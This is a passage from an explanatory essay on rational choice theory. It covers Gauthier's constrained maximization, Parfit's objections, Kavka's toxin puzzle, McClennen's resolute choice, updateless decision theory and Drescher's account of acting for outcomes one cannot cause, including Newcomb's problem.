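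This removes the step from a rational disposition to a rational act. Gauthier now assessed cooperation directly, as one player's part in a set of strategies that benefits both players. In 1986, he had started from the Foole's own standard and tried to show that someone who cared only about maximizing would have reason to become a constrained maximizer. The 2013 theory no longer starts there, so a Foole who still thinks a rational act is one that maximizes his own benefit can reply that Gauthier has simply adopted a different standard. Hurley reports Gauthier's answer that deliberation is meant to achieve agents' aims as well as possible, and that two people who both look for their best reply achieve their aims less well than two who don't.

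Gauthier kept some of his earlier view. Hurley describes how Gauthier compared morality to friendship. A person who acts only for his own benefit can't be a true friend, so he misses the benefits of friendship. Similarly, only people who treat a promise as a reason in itself get the benefits of morality. Gauthier also still required cooperation to be fair as well as efficient. He needed the fairness requirement because efficiency alone often doesn't determine which outcome to choose. In the earlier game of Chicken, the drivers get 3 each if both swerve, or 5 and 1 if only one does, and none of these outcomes is Pareto-superior to another.

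Gauthier acknowledged that most actual societies are neither efficient nor fair, and regarded his principle as a reason to reform them. *The Gauthier Contract* (2017) disputes how far the principle can guide anyone in practice, using the problem of "civic defection" to argue that even the revised theory is further from real circumstances than Gauthier supposed.

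## Is it rational to act on a rational disposition?

In 1984, two years before *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier tested the claim that it is rational to act on a rational disposition in the case of nuclear retaliation, where it is hardest to accept. According to MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier then held that an intention is rational if forming it maximizes the agent's expected utility, and that an act is rational if forming the intention to do it maximized that utility.

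Suppose a country would lose 10 if attacked and 5 more if it retaliated. If the chance of attack is 50% without a threat and 10% with one, the country expects to lose 5 without a threat and 1.5 (10% of 15) with a threat it sincerely intends to carry out. It should therefore form that intention. According to the 1984 theory, it should also retaliate if attacked, even though retaliating would then do nothing but add 5 to its losses.

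Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, called it a paradox that it may be right to form an intention to retaliate and wrong to fulfil it. Gauthier avoided the paradox by holding that fulfilling the intention is also right. He argued that nobody can accept a policy and consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit answered that the policy requires only the intention, because that is what deters the enemy. The same reasoning applies to Parfit's example of a man who takes a drug to protect himself from a robber. The crazy things the man does are unwelcome side effects of his policy, and he can accept them while still thinking them irrational.

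### The threat-ignorer on the island

In Parfit's main case against Gauthier, you and I share a desert island and can see each other's dispositions. You have become someone who carries out threats, and you plan to make me your slave by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. I stay free in the only way I can, by becoming someone who ignores threats, so that you will see no point in making them. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, I should refuse, even though you will then kill us both.

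In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted this conclusion. He later retreated to a weaker principle, and Parfit argued that he would have to retreat again.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if … | Ignoring the fatal threat | Keeping a promise you could secretly break |
|---|---|---|
| you had good reason to expect that acquiring it would make your life go better | Rational | Rational |
| you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better | Irrational, unless the disposition has already done you more good than dying now does harm | Rational, if being trustworthy has paid overall |
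| you have reason to believe that having it *now* makes your life go better | Irrational | Irrational |

Under Gauthier's revision, in the middle row, I may hand over the coconut, since your threat shows that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake. Parfit therefore changed the story so that I would have died some time ago if I had not been a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. The disposition has then made my life go better on the whole, so under the revised principle I should ignore your threat and die. In the new story, a rescue party has also just landed, so I would lose only the coconut by giving it to you. Gauthier would have to agree that I should now try to lose the disposition. Parfit could not see why it should be rational to act on a disposition that it is irrational to keep.

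The principle in the last row avoids this result, but it no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps me while I am negotiating an agreement. But once you have done your part, I am in the situation of Hobbes's Foole. I would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to cheat, unless I am negotiating another agreement at the same time.

Gauthier might say a trustworthy person can't break her word, so it makes no sense to tell her she should. Parfit replied that if I can't bring myself to hand over the coconut, that may excuse me, but it doesn't make my death a rational choice.

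### Gauthier gives up most threats

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of deterrence. He began with a story adapted from Hume, in which my crops ripen next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better by harvesting together. You will help me only if you believe I will help you afterwards. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, I will have nothing to gain by helping you. You can tell when I'm lying, so I need to give you a sincere assurance, which I can't do if I think keeping it will be irrational.

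His new test compares keeping a commitment with never having made one. Suppose mutual help is worth 3 to me, harvesting alone 1, and cheating 5. I should help you even though I could now get 5 by cheating, because 3 is more than the 1 I would have got without the assurance.

Threats usually fail this test. Suppose I threaten to let our shared lane go to ruin if you stop helping to maintain it, and you stop anyway. I would rather maintain the lane alone than have no lane, so carrying out the threat would leave me worse off than if I had never made it. Carrying it out would therefore be irrational, and if I know this, I can't sincerely make the threat.

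The test also rules out some useful assurances. In another of Gauthier's examples, harvesting alone is worth 5 to me. If you help me and I help you in return, I have an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. My expected payoff is 6.4, so I would like to promise my help. But if I'm unlucky, keeping the promise leaves me with 0 instead of 5, so by the test I should break it. You get 10 if I return your help and 0 if I don't. You can foresee that I will return it only if I'm lucky, so you expect 8 from helping me. You get 9 by not helping, so you don't help.

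MacIntosh notes that this promise has the structure of a threat, although it looks like an assurance. He also finds it odd that a person's aversion to harm should prevent her from deterring it. Finkelstein considers whether such theories could be saved by counting a chance of benefit as a benefit. Presumably I would then have gained something from my promise even if I was unlucky.

Gauthier could still count some of these commitments as rational by applying the test to whole policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money in one price war and still be better off than it would have been without the policy. He excluded "apocalyptic" threats. Carrying one out would lose the agent more than the whole policy could ever gain, so a rational agent can't sincerely make one, even if it would very probably work.

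Parfit had finished his paper by 1994 and did not discuss this version, but his revised island story seems to count against it. If my policy of ignoring threats once saved my life, then even with the bomb about to go off, I have done better than I would have without the policy, so by Gauthier's test I should still keep the coconut.

### The standard for judging acts

Gauthier's best defence is that his critics assume the standard he disputes. They treat action like belief. A belief is true or false however anyone arrived at it, and reasoning is good if it tends to lead to the truth. Likewise, they suppose, an act succeeds if it makes the agent's life go best from then on, and deliberation is good if it picks out such acts.

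Gauthier rejected the parallel. An agent wants a way of deliberating that will make her life go well, and it does this partly by making certain acts possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. He therefore called a deliberative procedure rational if using it has the best effects overall, and an act rational if a rational procedure supports it. On this view, the fact that I would gain by cheating you after the harvest doesn't show that helping you is irrational.

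Gauthier applied the view to Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and by morning you have nothing to gain by drinking it. Gauthier observed that most people would agree to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and the toxin on a timer, if that would convince the scholar. Deciding to drink it earns the same money and spares you the bad night. He thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

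Parfit denied that the orthodox theory does any worse here. Under that theory, too, people should acquire whatever dispositions will benefit them, and it differs from Gauthier's only in classing some of the resulting acts as irrational. Gauthier might answer that people can't easily become disposed to do what they think irrational, so they are better off believing his theory. But a belief can be useful without being true, and Gauthier allowed that a demon might reward false beliefs about rationality. Parfit also reported Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's original argument, which was that people should replace the orthodox theory with his by the orthodox theory's own standard. Kagan objected that Gauthier's theory is false if the orthodox theory is true, and that the orthodox theory's recommendation is worthless if that theory is false.

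These replies show that the benefits of accepting Gauthier's theory can't prove it, but they don't prove the orthodox theory either. To argue for the orthodox theory, Parfit relied on how hard it is to believe that the drugged man is rational when he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The example counts against judging acts by dispositions, but it seems to count less against the 1994 theory, because the man's madness protects him, rather than any way of deliberating.

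### Reverting after the other has moved

In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) objects to Gauthier while granting his principle that it is rational to act on whichever disposition it is best to have. Before you choose, the best disposition for me is constrained maximization, because you will see it and cooperate. After you have chosen, my disposition can no longer affect your choice, so the best one for me is straight maximization. By Gauthier's principle, I should then switch and defect. You can foresee the switch, so you have no reason to cooperate.

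Gauthier could reply that the best disposition overall is one that I will not drop, since only that kind would have persuaded you. MacIntosh answered that the meaning of "overall" also changes with time, and that once you have moved, defecting is best from then on. If I have made the disposition impossible to drop, I will cooperate, but only because something in me forces me to. MacIntosh argued that his earlier paper leaves Gauthier with a dilemma. If the disposition overrides my preferences, it explains why I cooperate but doesn't justify it. If it changes my preferences, it has nothing left to constrain.

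MacIntosh chose to change the preferences. Suppose that before we meet, you and I each come to value cooperating with people who share this new preference, and that doing so is worth an extra 2.5 to each of us. If you cooperate, I now get 5.5 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If you defect, I get 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant choice, so each of us can cooperate as a straight maximizer. Judged by our old preferences, we each get 3 instead of 1.

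His general rule for such changes is that a set of preferences is rational to have if having a different set would not satisfy it better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma my old preferences fail this test, because I would satisfy them better by acquiring the new ones. The change also removes the temptation to revert, since I still want to cooperate after you have moved.

Sobel objected to judging preferences by the effects of having them. He thought a preference rational if it would survive full reflection on its object, whatever those effects. Suppose only people who don't want wealth ever become wealthy. A person who knows this may still rationally want wealth, because of what wealth is and what it makes possible. She might be better off if she stopped wanting it, but that wouldn't make her preference irrational.

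MacIntosh's rule extends to threats. A leader who hates harm and can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate should come to want to retaliate, and if deterrence fails, retaliating will then be rational for her. Kavka had described much the same change as a good person corrupting herself. MacIntosh accepts that many philosophers will call changing oneself in this way bad faith, but argues that forbidding it leads to contradictions. On Binmore's definition of payoffs, people who have changed in this way are no longer playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. MacIntosh can accept this, since he is explaining how they could rationally escape the dilemma.

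### What the argument assumes about other people

Binmore objected that Gauthier assumed people can see each other's dispositions and, without saying so, that they can commit themselves in advance. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no earlier stage at which players decide how they will choose and show each other the decision. Schelling's bargainers could bind themselves with contracts, bets or a detachable steering wheel. Gauthier's players have only their resolve, and Binmore asked what stops them from changing their minds. Gauthier answered that they have no reason to, which returns the argument to the dispute about which acts are rational.

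Sobel questioned Gauthier's assumption that a person choosing a disposition can take everyone else's as fixed. If others can see my disposition, it may influence theirs. In the earlier figures for translucent agents, a straight maximizer expected 0.40 when half the population was constrained, and a constrained maximizer expected 0.34 when one person in five was. Constraint was the better choice if half the population stayed constrained whatever I chose. But if my becoming constrained tempted enough others to become exploiters that the constrained share fell from half to one in five, I would expect 0.34 instead of the 0.40 I could have had as a straight maximizer.

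Sobel also used a three-player dilemma to show that cooperators can benefit even if they don't shut out straight maximizers, which Gauthier had denied. Two players are constrained and cooperate, while the third always defects. One of the cooperators gets 3. If he became a straight maximizer, his partner would expect only 1 from cooperating alone and would defect too, leaving him with 2. He therefore does better by remaining constrained, even though the third player takes advantage of both cooperators.

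Constrained maximizers may fail to cooperate even with perfect knowledge of each other's dispositions. In "Deriving Morality from Rationality" (1991), the philosopher Holly Smith pointed out that a constrained maximizer has to predict an agent who is also predicting her. Mintoff explained that this is why both might hold back. Writers who modelled the players as programs found ways to stop this regress of predictions. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) adds that each player must be able to detect dispositions, and that how well each can do so must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

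### Judging acts by policies

Some of these objections apply only to Gauthier. He hoped to derive morality from self-interest, so it is a problem for him that his argument gives the strong no reason to spare people who have nothing to offer them or who can't tell when they are being deceived. It is not a problem for a theory of rational choice that isn't meant to supply a morality.

Smith's problem is more general, because it arises whenever two agents each make their choice depend on the other's. A theory can't avoid it when two such agents meet, but it can in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is reliable by stipulation and his behavior doesn't depend on what the agent predicts about him.

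MacIntosh's problem of reversion arises only if the agent asks again which disposition is best after the other player has moved. An updateless agent doesn't ask again, because what it learns later doesn't change its ranking of policies. But Parfit's original example then applies to it in full. If ignoring threats was the best policy at the start, the agent keeps the coconut and dies. Yudkowsky's agent also dies when it refuses to pay a ransom to someone who has irrevocably decided to destroy the universe. Gauthier gave up the view that acting on the disposition is rational in such cases, but updateless decision theory requires it.

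Any such theory must also specify which starting point counts. Suppose a theatre would have paid me £1,000 to become someone who sings whenever a bell rings, but never made the offer. I have no reason to sing when I hear a bell, even though acquiring the disposition would have been profitable if the theatre had made the offer. Puzzles like Newcomb's problem specify what the agent could expect before the prediction. Gauthier's principles, however, come from a bargain that nobody struck, so he needs to explain why people should keep to its terms rather than those of another bargain. An updateless agent likewise needs a reason to judge its policies by one set of initial probabilities when another set would lead to different acts.

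## McClennen's resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen applied Gauthier's question about dispositions to plans. Suppose you made the best plan available and have since learned nothing that it didn't allow for. Can it be rational to carry out the plan even if you would choose differently starting now? McClennen argued that it can, in papers from the 1980s and in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The book contributed to a debate among economists about people who make plans and then abandon them.

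### Three ways of facing a later choice

The debate goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which considers a consumer planning his spending over a future period. The consumer may depart from his plan even though his desires and means turn out exactly as he expected. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains the possible responses with an example from the economist Peter Hammond (1976). A man is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and he would rather never start than become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to go on.

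- A **myopic** chooser takes whatever looks best at each point. He starts, meaning to stop, and becomes an addict.
- A **sophisticated** chooser predicts what he will choose later and plans around it. He sees that he wouldn't stop, so he never starts.
- A **resolute** chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out. He takes the drug for a while and stops.

Strotz described the first two, and McClennen developed the third. Strotz suggested that nobody could carry out such a plan without some device to bind them. That is plausible for an addictive drug, but McClennen's central cases involve no craving.

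### A choice between gambles

Suppose you would rather have $2,400 for certain than a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but would rather have a 33% chance of $2,500 than a 34% chance of $2,400. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew attention to preferences like these in 1979. No one who maximizes expected utility can have them. If *u* measures how much you value each sum, your first preference means that

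*u*($2,400) > (33/34)*u*($2,500) + (1/34)*u*($0).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 and adding 0.66*u*($0) gives

0.34*u*($2,400) + 0.66*u*($0) > 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.67*u*($0),

so you ought to prefer the 34% chance of $2,400.

McClennen spread these gambles over two choices. If you go down at the first choice, you have a 34% chance of $2,401 and a 66% chance of $1. If you go up, you have a 66% chance of nothing and a 34% chance of reaching a second choice, between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500.

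Going up and then gambling gives you a 33% chance of $2,500 overall. Going up and then playing safe gives you a 34% chance of $2,400. Going down gives you the same as going up and playing safe, plus a dollar whatever happens. McClennen assumes that the extra dollar is too little to make you give up the gamble, so at the start you rank the gambling plan first, going down second and the safe plan last.

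| Chooser | First choice | Second choice, if reached | Overall prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Up, planning to gamble | Takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | Down | None | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Up, planning to gamble | Gambles | 33% chance of $2,500 |

The myopic chooser ends up with the prospect she likes least. If the same draw decides what happens on both routes, she is a dollar worse off than if she had gone down. The sophisticated chooser keeps the dollar but gives up the prospect she likes best.

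A small change to the example makes the sophisticated chooser lose a dollar too. Suppose that going down now gives a 33% chance of $2,499 and a 67% chance of losing $1. She still predicts she would play safe after going up, and she still prefers the gamble, even at a dollar less, to a 34% chance of $2,400. So she goes down. A resolute chooser who goes up and gambles gets a dollar more than she does, whatever the draw. Jaffray (1999) gives a similar example in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities* and observes that people generally regard choosing such a dominated strategy as irrational.

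### Which condition to give up

McClennen traced the differences between the three choosers to three conditions that a rational sequence of choices might have to meet.

- **Dynamic consistency** requires you to choose later what your plan told you to choose.
- **Separability** requires you to choose at each point as you would if the remaining choices were the whole problem. What might have happened earlier makes no difference.
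- **Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence** requires you to value a plan equally whether you carry it out step by step or set a machine at the start to do it for you.

The myopic chooser violates dynamic consistency and the resolute chooser violates separability. The sophisticated chooser violates the last condition, because she would set a machine to go up and gamble but would reject the same plan if she had to carry it out herself.

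In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa had shown why something must be given up, using the Allais paradox, the best-known case of preferences that conflict with expected utility. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get a prize that Raiffa leaves unspecified for now. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. You announce at 8:55 what you will choose if the ball is white, you draw at 9:00, and you choose at 9:05.

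Raiffa asked whether your choice at 9:05 should depend on what the orange prize would have been, and whether your announcement should differ from your choice. If you answer no to both, you must make the same announcement whatever the orange prize is, but most people don't. If the orange prize is $1 million, they prefer to take the certain million after a white ball, because that guarantees $1 million overall. If the orange prize is nothing, they prefer the gamble, which gives them a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million.

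Hammond took results like this as an argument for expected utility. He held that a person should value acts only by their consequences, and a branch that can no longer occur is not a consequence of anything you can now do. By applying this principle consistently throughout a decision tree, he derived the independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. The people in Raiffa's example violate this axiom. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends separability against resolute choice on similar grounds. In his view, the fact that you could have chosen a better option earlier is no reason to rule out an option now.

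The economist Mark Machina replied that Hammond's principle assumes what is at issue. An expected utility is a sum, and each possible outcome contributes the same amount to it whatever the others are. Someone who values gambles this way can ignore the branches that did not occur, but someone whose valuation depends on the gamble as a whole has no reason to treat the rest of it as a new gamble. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, described a risk that you have borne as gone in the sense of "consumed", not in the sense of irrelevant.

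His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than decide herself. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. The mother gives the treat to Abigail, because Benjamin has already had his chance.

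A defender of separability can say that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. The mother's reason for refusing then concerns the outcome itself. This seems right about the mother, but the same reply could excuse any violation. If "getting nothing after turning down a certain million" also counts as a different outcome, Raiffa's subjects may be maximizing expected utility after all, and separability no longer rules anything out.

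Dropping separability also has a practical drawback. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, points out that a resolute chooser's decision depends on everything that might have happened but didn't. Machina suggested that events from long ago may matter so little that she can ignore them.

### The toxin puzzle

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Gauthier later adapted, a billionaire offers you $1 million for intending to drink a toxin that would make you ill for a day. In the original version, a reliable device reads your intention at midnight. You are due to drink the next afternoon, but you may change your mind before then and still keep the money. Kavka ruled out bets, hypnosis and other outside arrangements that would give you a reason to drink or make you drink.

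Kavka thought most people would fail to get the money. You know now that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, so on his view of intention you can't now intend to drink. A sophisticated chooser reasons this way, predicts that she won't drink, and gets nothing. A resolute chooser forms the intention, gets the million and drinks. If she would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, she comes out $990,000 ahead.

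A myopic chooser might do better than either. At midnight she sincerely plans to drink, because that is the best plan and she hasn't thought about what she will want tomorrow. In the afternoon she pours the toxin away and keeps the whole million. But this works only if she fails to foresee her obvious change of mind. Resolute choosers therefore do best among people who understand their own future choices, the people Kavka's argument was about.

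Kavka would tell the resolute chooser that the benefit of having intended to drink is no reason to drink. She can agree that she has no reason to drink if she considers the afternoon by itself, but she rejects separability, which would require her to consider it that way.

### What resolute choice adds to constrained maximization

McClennen first applied resolute choice to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1985, in the same collection as Gauthier's early version of constrained maximization. He returned to the subject in 1988 to repair Gauthier's theory. Gauthier had argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, and then needed a further principle to show that it is rational to act like one. McClennen thought a theory of plans would make that principle unnecessary.

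Consider a player who moves second and whose reasoning the first player can see. She would get the most, 5, if he cooperated and she defected, but he won't cooperate if she plans to defect. She can therefore plan to return his cooperation and get 3, or plan to defect and get 1. She adopts the first plan. Once he has cooperated, a separable comparison would favour defecting, by 5 to 3. But McClennen held that when she is carrying out a plan like this, she *prefers* to cooperate.

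On McClennen's account, a rational agent never acts against the preferences she has at the time. She maximizes her preferences among the acts open to her, though not her preferences among outcomes considered separately, so he thought the name "constrained maximizer" might be misleading. He also insisted that she is not sacrificing herself for the group. In his view, rational people who know each other to be rational "owe it to themselves" to cooperate.

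McClennen contrasted this with a game in which cooperation needs no resolve. The players announce their moves to a referee, and each may revise his after hearing the other's. The referee carries out the moves only when both players stand by them. Neither player can defect alone, because the other would switch to defection too. An ordinary maximizer therefore cooperates.

MacIntosh also wanted cooperators to act on their preferences, but he had them come to value cooperation for itself, which changes their payoffs. McClennen kept the payoffs the same and let preferences among acts depend on the plan. He acknowledged that psychologists usually treat preferences that vary with context as a sign of irrationality, but replied that such preferences are sometimes useful "and hence rational". Parfit had denied that a disposition is rational because it is useful, and he could deny the same of preferences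 for the same reason. On McClennen's account, the second player's choice agrees with her preferences, but a critic can still ask whether those preferences are rational.

Gauthier's 1994 paper called McClennen's book "groundbreaking" but did not discuss it. He discussed it in 1997, in "Resolute Choice and Rational Deliberation: A Critique and a Defense". According to *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), he had argued in 1996 that his test for keeping assurances also covers resolutions to resist temptation. In 1997 he doubted this, because a person does not relate to her past selves as she relates to other people. Part of the reason to keep faith with others is that we regard them as ends in themselves, and Gauthier thought we do not regard our earlier selves that way.

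The 2017 paper objects that Gauthier can't appeal to this difference if he wants to justify resolution purely as a means to the agent's own ends. Appealing to it would give the agent a reason to keep a promise to a neighbour, but not the self-interested reason Gauthier set out to give the Foole.

McClennen's later work moved from a single person's plans to shared rules. In his essay in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection written for Gauthier, he argues that people need a resolute commitment to rules to reach outcomes that are Pareto optimal for the group.

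### Whether the later self gains

If a resolute agent prefers what her plan requires when she carries it out, her preferences have changed, and ordinary maximizing explains what she does. If she doesn't prefer it, she is acting against her preferences, which looks irrational. In 1988 McClennen held that she does prefer it, but Lotito describes the 1990 version of resolute choice as intentionally making a choice that one "disprefers".

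McClennen needed to explain why the later self should go along with the earlier one, and he answered that both gain. In his 1990 book he described resolute choice as a "cooperative arrangement" between a person's present self and her relevant future selves. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* illustrates the idea with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give in, and so is inclined to have her dentist wire her jaw shut. The numbers are the values she places on each outcome, before the diet and during it.

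| | Stick to the diet | Wire the jaw shut | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Irene beforehand** | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Irene during the diet** | 3 | 1 | 5 |

A sophisticated Irene expects to abandon an unaided diet. She values that outcome at 1 and the wire at 4, so she goes to the dentist. If she can be resolute, her earlier self gets 5 instead of 4 and her later self, during the diet, gets 3 instead of 1, so both do better than they would with the wire. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief will help the later Irene keep to the diet.

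But the later Irene has already avoided the wire. She can now stick to the diet, which is worth 3, or break it, which is worth 5. She is in the position of Hobbes's Foole after the other party has performed, except that the other party is her earlier self.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* develops this objection with a person who plans to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break but, after watching it, would rather watch a second than go back to work. Throughout the afternoon she prefers one episode to none, so resolution always serves her better than leaving the television off. But if her preferences after the first episode determine what she should do then, resisting is no longer her best strategy. If she instead has a deeper, more stable aim, such as getting her work done, she should already stop for the sake of that aim, and she doesn't need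 a theory of resolution.

McClennen's two gambles avoid part of this problem, because the agent's desire for money never changes. But his claim that both selves gain fails in his own example. Suppose she has gone up and reached the second choice, where the same draw would have given her $2,401 for certain if she had gone down. When she compares the two options apart from her plan, she prefers the $2,401 to the gamble the plan requires, so her later self would have done better if she had been sophisticated. In the altered version, where going down costs a dollar, the later self does gain, because the gamble she faces is a dollar better than the one she would have had. The claim that both selves gain therefore supports resolute choice where sophistication would lead to a dominated strategy, but not in every case where the earlier self would like the later one to obey.

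Jaffray thinks a person's selves should find it easier to cooperate than separate players do, since parts of one mind can't bluff or betray each other. But he grants that a later self may not care about branches it will never reach. He proposes a compromise in which each later self can veto any plan that would leave it worse off by more than a fixed amount. If the amount is large enough, no self vetoes any plan and the person is fully resolute.

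### Resolute and updateless choice

Wakker describes resolute choice as a procedure in which the agent lists every strategy the decision tree allows, works out the probabilities of the outcomes under each, picks the strategy with the best outcome probabilities, and follows it throughout. Dai's updateless agent does nearly the same with its policies. Both kinds of agent may choose an act partly because of a branch that can no longer occur.

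They drop separability for different reasons. McClennen and Machina wanted to allow for people who don't maximize expected utility, whereas updateless decision theory keeps expected utility. If nobody is predicting the agent, a maximizer's best initial plan normally remains the best one at every point she reaches, so she doesn't need resolve to follow it. A predictor changes this, because what happens in one branch may then depend on what the agent would do in another.

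They also differ over why the later self keeps to the plan. A resolute chooser revises her beliefs as she learns more and can see that she would choose differently if she chose afresh, but she keeps to her plan because she adopted it. An updateless agent has no such conflict, since it still ranks policies by the probabilities it had at the start. Yudkowsky said in a discussion of Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, that such an agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would want, and that it denies that doing what is best in the branch it finds itself in was ever the principle of rational choice.

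The difference matters when an agent never had a chance to plan. Suppose you first hear of Newcomb's problem while standing in front of two transparent boxes, with the million in view. An updateless agent still leaves the thousand, but a resolute chooser has made no resolution to keep. According to Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, however, McClennen allowed that a person may consider what she *would* have resolved had she thought about it earlier. This brings him much closer to updateless choice, though it weakens his appeal to an arrangement between actual selves. That appeal would not help in counterfactual mugging either, where the agent pays $100 for the sake of a prize it could have won only if a coin had landed the other way, because the self who pays gets nothing back.

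Sylvester, commenting on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, observed that McClennen's book is unclear about what resoluteness is. It sometimes seems to be an ability to commit oneself internally and sometimes a way of responding to the history of a decision, and a person could have one without the other. Sylvester also corrected Soto's claim that causal and evidential decision theorists are dynamically unstable because they want to commit to paying and then don't pay. A sophisticated chooser who refuses to pay isn't departing from a plan, because she never planned to pay.

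Dai replied that something is still wrong with her. Before she learned how the coin had landed, she would have turned herself into an agent that pays, if she could. He called the missing property "self-endorsement". Sylvester connected it with the philosophical literature on whether a decision theory recommends itself, and agreed that sophisticated choice might fail this test. Soto then said he calls a theory stable if it always prescribes the same acts as its own resolute version. Sylvester thought this begged the question, because a sophisticated chooser fails such a test by definition and can reasonably ask why she should care about passing it.

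Soto's own doubts about updateless choice concern agents who start from different beliefs. Letting later acts depend on what an agent learns can help it respond well, but can also let others exploit it. An updateless agent has to use its initial probabilities to decide how much of this dependence to allow, so two agents with different initial probabilities may commit to policies that clash. McClennen's selves share a mind and can settle on one plan, while separate updateless agents may have settled on their plans before they meet.

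## Drescher's account of acting for what one cannot cause

The computer scientist Gary Drescher argued that an agent can rationally act for the sake of something that *would be so* if it acted that way, even when the act doesn't cause it. He tried to justify the same kind of act as McClennen and Gauthier, but without appealing to McClennen's commitment to a plan or Gauthier's disposition that other people can see. In *Good and Real* (2006), he made this argument part of a larger attempt to explain consciousness, choice and ethics in a purely mechanical universe. He went through the main steps in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

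### Choice machines

In the talk, Drescher imagines a virtual world run by a computer program. The program specifies the world's starting state and the rules for calculating everything that happens next, so events can go only one way. An agent in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It prefers the fruit, so it moves right.

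Drescher calls such an agent a **choice machine**. For each act open to it, the machine computes what would be true if it did that act, then does the act whose result it prefers. Drescher thinks that a fixed outcome doesn't imply that the machine isn't really choosing. A computer really does add up a list of numbers, even though the total was already determined. In his July 2006 review of the book, Tom Clark quotes a passage where Drescher makes the same point about a motor, which really exerts force even if its turning was predetermined.

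In such a world, an agent that thinks ahead gets more fruit than one that moves at random or gives up. That is a reason to reject the fatalist's argument that choosing is pointless because nobody can change what will happen. The agent that thinks ahead avoids the cliff because it has worked out what would happen if it went left, so it has to reason about an action it was never going to take.

One reader of the talk's transcript thought Drescher had conceded too much to the fatalist by calling the agent's act unalterable. Determinism implies that a different act is incompatible with the actual laws and past taken together, but not that the act could not have been different. The reader added that Drescher's main argument still holds after this correction.

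### The raised hand

Drescher's next example concerns the past. He assumes that only one history can follow from any complete state of the universe. He then defines a predicate *P* that is true of such a state if and only if the laws of physics, applied to it, imply that his right hand is raised a billion years later.

Suppose that, on a whim, Drescher would like *P* to have been true of the universe a billion years ago. He only needs to raise his hand now, or keep it down if he wants *P* to have been false. Neither choice changes the past or causes *P* to have been true or false, since causes come before their effects. Even so, he can't reasonably expect to raise his hand and find that *P* was false. He concludes that he has exactly as much choice about *P* as about his hand, whose position is equally fixed in a deterministic world. If he left his hand down because he can't change the past,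 he would be making the fatalist's mistake.

The example depends on what would have been different if Drescher had kept his hand down. The actual past and laws together guarantee that the hand goes up, so one of them would have had to be different. Drescher supposes that it would have been the past. Schwarz describes the opposite intuition, that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same whatever you had chosen. Lewis's theory of counterfactual conditionals mostly fits this intuition, because it keeps the past as it was until shortly before the act and allows a small breach of the laws. On that theory, *P* would still have been true if Drescher had kept his hand down, so he has no choice about whether *P* is true.

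Drescher mentioned Lewis's theory and a later one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in his talk. He thought neither was necessarily the right one for choosing what to do.

### From the raised hand to Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a million dollars depends on a predicate very like *P*, so an agent can have reason to care about such a predicate, however contrived it may seem. In Drescher's version, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the agent and her surroundings a few minutes beforehand, then simulates them faster than real time. He puts the million in the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes that box alone.

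If you were to take one box, the world at the time of the snapshot would have been in a state that leads to that choice, so the simulation would have shown it and the million would be there. If you were to take both, the earlier state would have been different and the box would be empty. Drescher calls this connection between an act and something the agent wants a **subjunctive means-end relation**. On his account, you should take one box for the sake of the million, even though taking it doesn't cause the million to be there.

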